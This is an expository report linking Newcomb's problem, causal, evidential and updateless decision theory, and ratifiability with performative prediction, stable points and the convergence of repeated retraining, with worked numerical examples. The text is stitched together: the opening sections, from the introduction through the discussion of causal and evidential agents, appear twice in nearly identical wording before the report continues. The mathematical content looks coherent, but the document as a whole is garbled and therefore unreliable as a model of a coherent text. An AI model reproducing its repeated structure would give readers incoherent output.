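# Performative prediction, decision-dependent distributions and Newcomb-like environments

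## Newcomb's problem and the choice between actions and policies

Theories of learning and decision-making usually treat an environment as responding to an agent's actions, so the task is to find the actions with the best outcomes. Some environments also respond to the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of autonomous cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers do not know which kind of day it is. Careful driving will presumably do better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everybody knows it, other drivers may start to cut the cars off and deny them right of way. Journeys would then take longer and some of the safety benefit would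 be lost, so the experiment's results would no longer apply to the fleet.

An environment is Newcomb-like if its outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy, and not only on the actions the agent takes. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing an action in every situation. Several fields study this dependence under different names. In machine learning, performative prediction concerns models whose deployment changes the data they forecast. Some operations researchers work on robust optimization in which the set of possible distributions depends on the decision. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with imprecise beliefs, has its own way of representing environments that depend on the policy. Newcomb's problem, from philosophy, is small enough to work through by hand in each of these frameworks.

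### The problem and a version in small numbers

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

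The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a conflict between two principles of choice in this problem. Under the principle of dominance, the agent should take both boxes, because together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the forecast was. Under the principle of expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act, the agent should take only the opaque box, because agents who do so very probably find the million and agents who take both very probably do not.

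*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with smaller stakes, in which the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

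The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, reads the agent's policy, and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + 1 − α.

A perfect predictor (α = 1) predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5, the prediction is a fair coin toss, independent of the agent. A predictor with accuracy between these values can be modelled as simulating the agent with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise guessing at random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a 75% accurate predictor this way, with equal probabilities of simulating and guessing.

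The value of a policy follows from the payoffs in a few steps, worked here. The agent takes the opaque box in either case, so that box contributes 10q on average. The transparent box contributes 1 whenever the agent two-boxes, which is 1 − p on average. Together:

V(p) = 10q + 1 − p.

Putting in the expression for q gives

V(p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α.

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy lies at one end. The slope is positive when α exceeds 0.55, so the agent does best to one-box every time above that threshold and to two-box every time below it. At 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. Aryal and colleagues report the same threshold, and the agent they built chose the better policy on both sides of it.

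| Accuracy α | Always one-box (10α) | Always two-box (11 − 10α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold depends on the stakes. With Nozick's dollar amounts, the same algebra gives a threshold of 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than chance would be enough.

### What causal, evidential and updateless agents hold fixed

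A defender of two-boxing can accept every step of this arithmetic except the substitution of q, because the prediction has already been made and the box is already full or empty. If q is fixed while p rises from 0 to 1, V falls by 1, whatever the value of q. If q changes with p, the same rise also adds 10(2α − 1) through the opaque box, which at α = 0.9 is a gain of 8 against the loss of 1. The partial derivative of V with respect to p is −1, and the total derivative is 20α − 11.

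Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the act would bring about. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis gave it a form that makes the fixed part explicit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. List the possible combinations Kᵢ of everything the agent cannot influence, and give each a probability that does not vary with the act. The expected utility of an act A is then

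EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) U(Kᵢ & A).

The running example has two such combinations, a full box (probability q) and an empty one (probability 1 − q). One-boxing is worth 10q, and two-boxing is worth 11q + (1 − q) = 10q + 1. Two-boxing is worth 1 more for every q, so a causal agent two-boxes even against a perfect predictor.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, so it does not hold fixed anything that the act is evidence about. For an agent who expects to choose one option or the other outright, the probability that the box is full given one-boxing is α. One-boxing is then worth 10α and two-boxing 11 − 10α, as in the table above, so the evidential agent one-boxes when α exceeds 0.55. The standard objection is that such an agent pursues signs of good outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. Suppose a medical condition causes both an illness and a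 liking for some harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. Aryal and colleagues raise the related objection that the evidential agent gets Newcomb's problem right without modeling its causal structure, and can go wrong in similar cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, finds that neither evidential nor causal decision theory gets every case right, and he too states his replacement in terms of the facts that a decision does not causally affect.

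One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer gets the most money available given what is already in the boxes. They can add that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing would still be irrational. I think this answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Both sides can now agree on which disposition makes more money, but they still disagree about whether rationality is a property of single acts or of the policies that produce them.

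## Newcomb's problem and the choice between actions and policies

Theories of learning and decision-making usually assume that an environment responds only to an agent's actions, so the task is to find the actions with the best outcomes. Some environments also respond to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of autonomous cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers do not know which to expect. Careful driving will presumably do better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everybody knows it, other drivers may start to cut the cars off and deny them right of way. This would lengthen journeys and remove some of the safety benefit, so the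 experiment's results would no longer apply to the fleet.

An environment is Newcomb-like if its outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy, not only on the actions the agent takes. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, that gives the agent's action in every situation. Several fields study this dependence under different names. In machine learning, performative prediction concerns models whose deployment changes the data they forecast. Some operations researchers work on robust optimization in which the set of possible distributions depends on the decision. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with imprecise beliefs, has its own way of representing an environment that reacts to a policy. Newcomb's problem, from philosophy, is small enough to work through by hand in all of these frameworks.

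### The problem and a version in small numbers

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

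The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out how two principles of choice conflict in Newcomb's problem. Under the principle of dominance, the agent should take both boxes, because they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone whatever the forecast was. Under the principle of expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act, the agent should take only the opaque box, because agents who do so very probably find the million and those who take both very probably do not.

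*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller stakes. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

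The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, reads the agent's policy, and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + 1 − α.

A perfect predictor (α = 1) predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5, the prediction is a coin toss independent of the agent. For accuracies in between, one can model the predictor as simulating the agent with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise guessing at random. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) models a predictor with 75% accuracy this way, as equally likely to simulate the agent or guess.

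The value of a policy follows from the payoffs in a few steps, worked here. The agent takes the opaque box in either case, so that box contributes 10q on average. The transparent box contributes 1 whenever the agent two-boxes, which is 1 − p on average. Together:

V(p) = 10q + 1 − p.

Putting in the expression for q gives

V(p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α.

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy lies at one end. When α is above 0.55, the slope is positive and the agent does best to one-box every time; below 0.55, it should always two-box. At 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. Aryal and colleagues report the same threshold, and the agent they built chose the better policy on both sides of it.

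| Accuracy α | Always one-box (10α) | Always two-box (11 − 10α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold depends on the stakes. By the same algebra, it is 0.5005 with the original dollar amounts, so a predictor barely better than chance would be enough.

### What causal, evidential and updateless agents hold fixed

A defender of two-boxing can accept every step of this arithmetic except the substitution of q, because the prediction has already been made and the box is already full or empty. For any fixed q, raising p from 0 to 1 lowers V by 1. If q moves with p, the same rise also adds 10(2α − 1) through the opaque box, which at α = 0.9 is a gain of 8 against the loss of 1. The partial derivative of V with respect to p is −1, and the total derivative is 20α − 11.

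Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the act would bring about. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis gave it a form that makes the fixed part explicit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. List the possible combinations Kᵢ of everything the agent cannot influence, and give each a probability that does not vary with the act. The expected utility of an act A is then

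EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) U(Kᵢ & A).

The running example has two such combinations, a full box (probability q) and an empty one (probability 1 − q). One-boxing is worth 10q, and two-boxing is worth 11q + (1 − q) = 10q + 1. Two-boxing is worth 1 more for every q, so a causal agent two-boxes even against a perfect predictor.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, so it does not hold fixed anything the act is evidence about. For an agent who expects to do one thing or the other outright, the probability that the box is full given one-boxing is α. One-boxing is then worth 10α and two-boxing 11 − 10α, as in the table above, so the evidential agent one-boxes when α exceeds 0.55. The standard objection is that such an agent pursues signs of good outcomes when it should pursue the outcomes themselves. Suppose a medical condition causes both an illness and a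 liking for some harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be evidence of better health but would not improve it. Aryal and colleagues similarly object that the evidential agent gets Newcomb's problem right without modeling its causal structure, and can go wrong in other problems. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, finds that neither theory gets every case right, and he too states his replacement in terms of the facts that a decision does not causally affect.

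One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can add that a rational person who expected to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing would still be irrational. This answer is consistent, but it concedes that the disposition to one-box earns more. Both sides can then agree on that point and disagree only about whether to assess single acts or the policies that produce them.

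Cooper and colleagues study a way to get a causal agent to one-box without changing its decision rule. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation, so its choice might influence the prediction. With a perfect predictor and equal credence in the two possibilities, one-boxing in the running example gains 10 if the agent is the simulation, because its choice causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses 1 if the agent is real. The expected gain is 4.5.

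Updateless decision theory starts from the policy directly. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X and must return an output. The algorithm considers every program it cares about that runs S, or runs something logically equivalent to S, and picks the output whose consequences across all those programs are best. A predictor who computes what S will do is part of one such program, so the prediction varies with the choice. The algorithm does no explicit Bayesian updating on X. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a later version in which the algorithm scores whole input-output mappings before it sees any input:

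EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

Here f is a mapping, E runs over the possible histories, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight that the algorithm gives to E if it supposes that it implements f. The algorithm finds the best mapping f* once, then returns f*(X) whatever X turns out to be. Its starting assessment of the possible histories under each mapping stays fixed. In the running example nothing is left to observe, so the mapping reduces to the number p, and EU(f) is V(p).

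The hard part is M, which Wei Dai leaves to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", treating uncertainty about the consequences of one's own computation as an open problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain that picking the best action requires a function from actions to outcomes. An agent that is itself part of the world, perhaps alongside copies or trustworthy predictions of itself, doesn't have such a function readily available. The running example avoids this difficulty by stipulating a formula for q that gives the predictor's behavior for every p.

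The time at which the agent chooses its policy also matters. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent who picks a policy at any later time will still two-box, because the policy comes too late to influence the prediction. Moving from acts to policies therefore settles Newcomb's problem only if the prediction varies with the policy in the agent's calculation.

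### Ratifiable policies

Newcomb's problem led the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to introduce another test of a choice, ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. Bell and colleagues extend the idea to policies, calling a policy ratifiable if every action it selects is best given that the agent follows that policy. To apply the test, one holds fixed the environment the policy has produced and looks for a better action.

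Always one-boxing is not ratifiable. It makes the predictor likely to fill the box, but the agent would then get 1 more by taking both boxes. The same holds for every policy that one-boxes with probability p > 0, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the running example. At α = 0.9, always two-boxing earns 2, while always one-boxing would earn 9.

In other problems the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and goes there, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Bell and colleagues give the agent a reward of 10 for avoiding Death, and have Death choose each city with the same probability as the agent. An agent who stays with probability p then earns 20p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at 5 when p is one half. At that point both cities are equally good, so the policy is ratifiable. At any other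 p, the agent would prefer the city it is less likely to choose.

### Reading a policy and predicting an action

Newcomb's problem can be modeled with two kinds of predictor. One reads the policy and forecasts from the probability p. The other predicts the action the agent will actually take and is right with probability α. The two are equivalent for an agent who never randomizes. If the agent does randomize, they still give the same V(p), because the second predictor expects one-boxing with overall probability pα + (1 − p)(1 − α), which equals q.

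The two predictors differ in what each action earns. In an example constructed for this report, p = 0.5 and α = 0.9. The policy-reader fills the box half the time, regardless of how the agent's randomization falls, so one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 6. Against a predictor of the single action, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. The agent averages 5.5 in both cases, but if it learned from its own rewards, it would conclude that it should two-box against the policy-reader and one-box against the action predictor.

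Bell and colleagues therefore count a problem as policy-dependent only when the predictor reads the policy. When the predictor instead foresees the action with fixed accuracy, one can assign each action a fixed distribution of rewards, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, in which outcomes depend on the current state and action. A causal decision theorist would still object that the action does not cause the reward this model assigns to it. When the predictor reads the policy, the rewards of both actions depend on p. Bell and colleagues think this case is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the distribution it draws from.

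The distinction between actions and policies also affects the evidential agent. It one-boxes only as long as it treats its action as evidence about its policy. Once it is certain of its policy, its action gives it no further evidence about what a predictor that reads its policy put in the box, so it expects a payoff 1 higher from two-boxing.

With a policy-reader, the environment has a response map, a function from the agent's policy to the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces. In the running example, the map reduces to a linear function from p to q. Other response maps are nonlinear. For example, Cooper and colleagues, who use the term "dependence functions", describe a prisoner whose twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when she cooperates with probability p.

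### A problem with an observation in it

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing important between adopting a policy and acting on it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent does. Omega, a predictor the agent knows is honest and accurate, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega appears, tells the agent that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again.

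When the coin lands tails, the agent knows the result before it answers, and its answer determines what Omega would have paid on heads. According to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Letting the prediction vary with the policy is therefore not enough to determine what the agent should do. That also depends on whether the agent uses the probabilities it had before the toss or the ones it has now.

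Anyone who optimizes in a Newcomb-like environment treats some quantities as constants and others as functions of the policy, often without stating this choice. Which quantities does each formalism hold fixed during optimization?

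## How performative prediction describes data that react to a model

A bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank responds by charging a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Standard supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, leaves this effect out because it assumes the data come from the same distribution whatever the model predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example and replaces the single distribution with one that depends on the model.

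*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, where both are numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a stronger result: accurate and efficient prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. These results concern accuracy, whereas Perdomo and colleagues start from a model's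 loss, and a model that can change what it predicts may lower its loss by being slightly inaccurate.

### The distribution map and its two solution concepts

A model has parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly it does on a data point z, such as an applicant's finances together with whether the applicant defaulted. The distribution map D takes each θ to the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. It is the response map of this framework. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

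PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

The parameters appear twice here, once in the loss and once in the distribution. The decoupled performative risk gives each appearance its own variable:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z ~ D(θ).

DPR(θ, θ′) is the loss that a model θ′ would have on the data that result from deploying θ, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). When θ is fixed, choosing θ′ is an ordinary machine learning problem, as *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out.

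The notation gives two definitions of a solution:

- A performative optimum is a θ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ). Both arguments move together.
- A performatively stable point is a θ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ′) over θ′. The data stay as θ made them, and no other model does better on them.

In a static problem, where the data distribution D does not depend on the model, performative stability and performative optimality coincide. Otherwise neither implies the other, although an optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable point.

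Stable points and optima also differ in how the bank can verify them. It can test whether a deployed model is stable by fitting the best model to the data it already has and comparing the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change the model. To verify an optimum, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce, and current data generally don't contain that information.

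### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the part of the bias that the feature explains and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

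They give the two solutions, and the steps are short enough to work here. Expanding the square gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − 2θ′(μ + εθ) + θ′².

For fixed θ, the best θ′ is μ + εθ. A stable point must equal its own best reply, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimum, set θ′ = θ before minimizing:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The minimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the results are as follows.

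| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | True probability when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (θ = μ) | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 |
| Performative optimum | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly. The optimal model overstates the bias, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. On the data the optimal model produces, a model with θ = 0.225 would have a lower loss, 0.1994. But if the forecaster switched to that model, the coin would become slightly fairer and the loss would rise to 0.2005.

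There are two ways to reduce performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. In the coin example, moving from the stable point to the optimum worsens the fit to the old data by about 0.0008 but gains about 0.0014 from steering.

Such exaggeration also occurs beyond this coin. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study an expert rewarded by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report maximizes the expected score when reports cannot affect events. They prove that for every such rule there are environments with exactly one accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. In 948 randomly generated environments with five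 possible outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Those environments were toy models with linear responses, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasts.

Another weakness of stability is that more than one forecast can be stable. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers then use to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response function they choose, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the actual probability of a run match the forecast. All three forecasts are therefore stable, though the bank's customers would care which one was published.

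### Newcomb's problem as performative prediction

Newcomb's problem fits the same notation, in a translation worked here. The roles need some rearranging. The agent's policy takes the place of the deployed model, and Newcomb's predictor takes the place of the population that reacts to it. Let θ be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and let z be 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. A perfect predictor that reads the policy fills the box with probability θ, so D(θ) puts probability θ on z = 1. The loss is minus the average payoff in the running example:

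ℓ(z; θ) = −(10z + 1 − θ).

Averaging over z gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = −10θ − 1 + θ′ and PR(θ) = −9θ − 1.

Performative risk falls as θ rises to 1, so the performative optimum is to one-box every time, for a payoff of 10. For any fixed value of the first argument, the loss is lowest at θ′ = 0, so the only stable point is θ = 0, which means always two-boxing, for a payoff of 1. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, moving from two-boxing to one-boxing loses 1 in learning and gains 10 in steering.

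With an imperfect predictor of accuracy α, two-boxing is still the only stable point, and the optimum still switches at α = 0.55. At α = 0.5 the map is constant, so the problem is static.

Stable points in this translation are the same as ratifiable policies. Once the contents of the box are fixed, a policy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so a policy does at least as well as every other exactly when each action it might choose has the highest payoff. Performative stability and performative optimality also coincide in problems where ratifiability and optimality do, such as Death in Damascus.

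Oesterheld and colleagues draw the same connection in an appendix, for an expert who reports probabilities. They describe a game in which one player picks a report p to maximize the score S(p, q), while a second player picks q to match f(p), the probabilities that hold once the expert has reported p. If the two move simultaneously, the performatively stable reports are the Nash equilibria, where neither player gains by changing only their own move. If the first player commits before the second replies, the result is the performative optimum, which is a Stackelberg equilibrium. They note that the simultaneous game could arise inside a single agent that follows causal decision theory and believes that its report affects the score causally but affects f(p) only "acausally". That agent's only ratifiable decisions are equilibria of the game. The performative optimum corresponds to evidential epistemic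 decision theory, which applies evidential reasoning to the choice of what to believe. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an earlier forum version of this material, Treutlein and Hudson describe the stable solution as having a "stop-gradient" in front of the world's response. A stop-gradient is a machine learning operation that passes a number through unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. In the running example, adding it replaces the total derivative of the payoff with the partial one.

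This correspondence depends on the belief about f(p). A high interest rate causes some of the defaults, and a causal decision theorist at the bank would count them. Causal decision theory does not recommend ignoring this effect, as a bank does when it settles at a stable point. Stability matches causal reasoning only when the choice does not cause the response, as two-boxers believe about a prediction that has already been made.

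The set of stable points also depends on which parts of the problem go in the distribution map and which go in the loss. The first translation puts the contents of the box in the map and the agent's choice in the loss. Skyrms and Lewis make the same division between the facts an agent cannot influence and the act. If z instead recorded both the contents and the action, the loss would be minus the payoff recorded in z, with no separate θ in it. DPR(θ, θ′) would then equal −9θ − 1 for every θ′, so every policy would be stable, but the optimum would still be one-boxing.

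### What the map can depend on

The definition lets the population react to any feature of θ, because D takes the whole model as its argument. The population can therefore react even to how the model would behave on inputs that it never receives. Modeling counterfactual mugging requires this, because Omega's payment on heads depends on how the agent would answer a request that comes only on tails.

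*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), describes strategic classification as arguably the mechanism that researchers most often use for a distribution map. In lending, for example, each applicant starts with features x and changes them to the features x′ that maximize u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the benefit of the model's decision minus the cost of the change. In an example constructed for this report, an applicant has a credit score of 590 and finds a loan worth the cost of raising the score by 10 points but no more. If the bank lends from 600 upwards, it receives an application with a score of 600. If it lends only from 620, the applicant stays at 590 because the model would reject a score of 600. The bank's data therefore depend on how its model would treat a score that the bank never sees.

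This generality is convenient for proofs but often unrealistic, as Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Institutions usually keep their models private, so people can react only to the predictions or to some rough summary of them. Several researchers have therefore studied narrower maps. In one version, two models that give the same output on every input must bring about the same distribution, even if their parameters differ. A still narrower version, outcome performativity, leaves everyone's features unchanged and lets each person's outcome depend only on the prediction made about that person. The survey's example is a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives extra help to those at high risk. A student's chances then depend on that student's own risk score. (With a limited budget they would depend on other students' scores too, which the idealized version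 ignores.)

These distinctions determine whether a performative problem is also Newcomb-like. Under outcome performativity, each prediction affects the outcome as an ordinary action would, and what the model would have predicted in other cases makes no difference. The biased coin is a problem of this kind, and so is the bank's interest rate if applicants respond only to the rate they are charged. An agent could handle both by learning the effects of each prediction. Strategic applicants respond to the rule itself, so their behavior also depends on what the bank would decide in cases that don't occur.

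### One map for all time

Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) causally, as the distribution that results from setting the parameters to θ by intervention and letting everything downstream respond. In Newcomb's problem, this corresponds to making the choice before the predictor reads the policy, when even a causal decision theorist can endorse a disposition to one-box.

They also assume that the map never changes, so deploying the same model at different times must produce the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the environment therefore reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. The framework doesn't specify how long the reaction takes. They suggest that traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a new model treats them. If people's present behavior depends on earlier models,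 or if news of a model spreads slowly, the distribution can keep changing while the model stays the same. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) adds memory to the framework for such cases. In Newcomb's problem, a fixed map means that the predictor always uses the same method and keeps no record of previous rounds.

The map is the hardest part to obtain. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected one by deploying a series of real models and recording what happened. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried and would be tied to one model architecture. Collecting it could also be very expensive or unethical. Most of the evidence about methods in this field therefore comes from response maps that researchers specified in advance, either as formulas or as artificial reactions added to real datasets.

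How much a deployer knows about the map D largely determines which solution it can reach. Finding the optimum generally requires knowing how D behaves at models that haven't been deployed. A deployer with a good simulation of D can try many models without releasing them, but otherwise it learns about D only at the models it has deployed. Retraining on the latest data needs much less information, and under suitable conditions it converges to a stable point.

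## Retraining and what its stable points are worth

When a bank's default model starts to make more mistakes, the bank will usually fit a new model to its latest loans and deploy that one. The new model changes how applicants behave, so before long the bank has to retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization and ask when it settles. Each round replaces the current model θₜ with

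θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ′).

Retraining leaves a performatively stable point unchanged, since G(θ) = θ there. For the biased coin with the earlier values, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ. Retraining from 0.2 therefore gives 0.22, 0.222 and 0.2222, and the distance to the stable point shrinks tenfold each time.

### Why retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

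- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. A map is ε-sensitive if W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. The gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in the data.
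- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. As a function of θ, the loss bends upward at least as sharply as (γ/2)‖θ‖².

The argument, leaving aside the limits of the parameter space, starts with two models θ and θ′ a distance r apart. By sensitivity, their data distributions are at most εr apart. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given model then differs by at most βεr between the two distributions. G(θ′) minimizes the loss on the data from θ′, so the gradient at G(θ′) is zero on that data and at most βεr in size on the data from θ. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so G(θ) lies within (εβ/γ)r of G(θ′).

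One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, and retraining approaches a single stable point from any starting model. With a factor of 0.5, for example, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance to the stable point.

These calculations assume that the bank knows each distribution exactly. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on finite samples still gets close to the stable point and stays there, but the number of samples their bound requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They also analyze a procedure that reduces computation by taking only one gradient step before each new deployment. It converges to the same point, though their proof requires a stricter limit on ε.

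### When retraining goes in circles

Removing any one of these conditions can stop retraining from converging. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, scored by squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is below 1/2. A forecast of 0 brings about the outcome 1, so the next model forecasts 1, which brings about the outcome 0, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. No model is stable. The map from forecast to outcome jumps at 1/2, so no finite ε bounds its sensitivity. The performative optimum is a forecast of 1/2.

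Jumps of this kind occur wherever someone acts on a cutoff. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. For these patients, gradient descent would push forecasts above 70% down and forecasts below 70% up, so training would keep crossing the threshold. The forecast with the best expected accuracy is exactly 70%, but at that forecast the patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

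Retraining can also fail to converge when the data respond only very weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues take the linear loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome then becomes −ε, and retraining moves θ to 1. From any starting point except 0, the models alternate between 1 and −1, however small ε is. This happens because a linear loss has no curvature, so its minimum is at one end of the range whenever y is not 0.

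The performative risk in this example is εβθ² (derived here), so the stable point at 0 is also the optimum. But retraining alternates between the two worst models. Each new model has a loss of −εβ on the data it was trained on and +εβ on the data its deployment produces.

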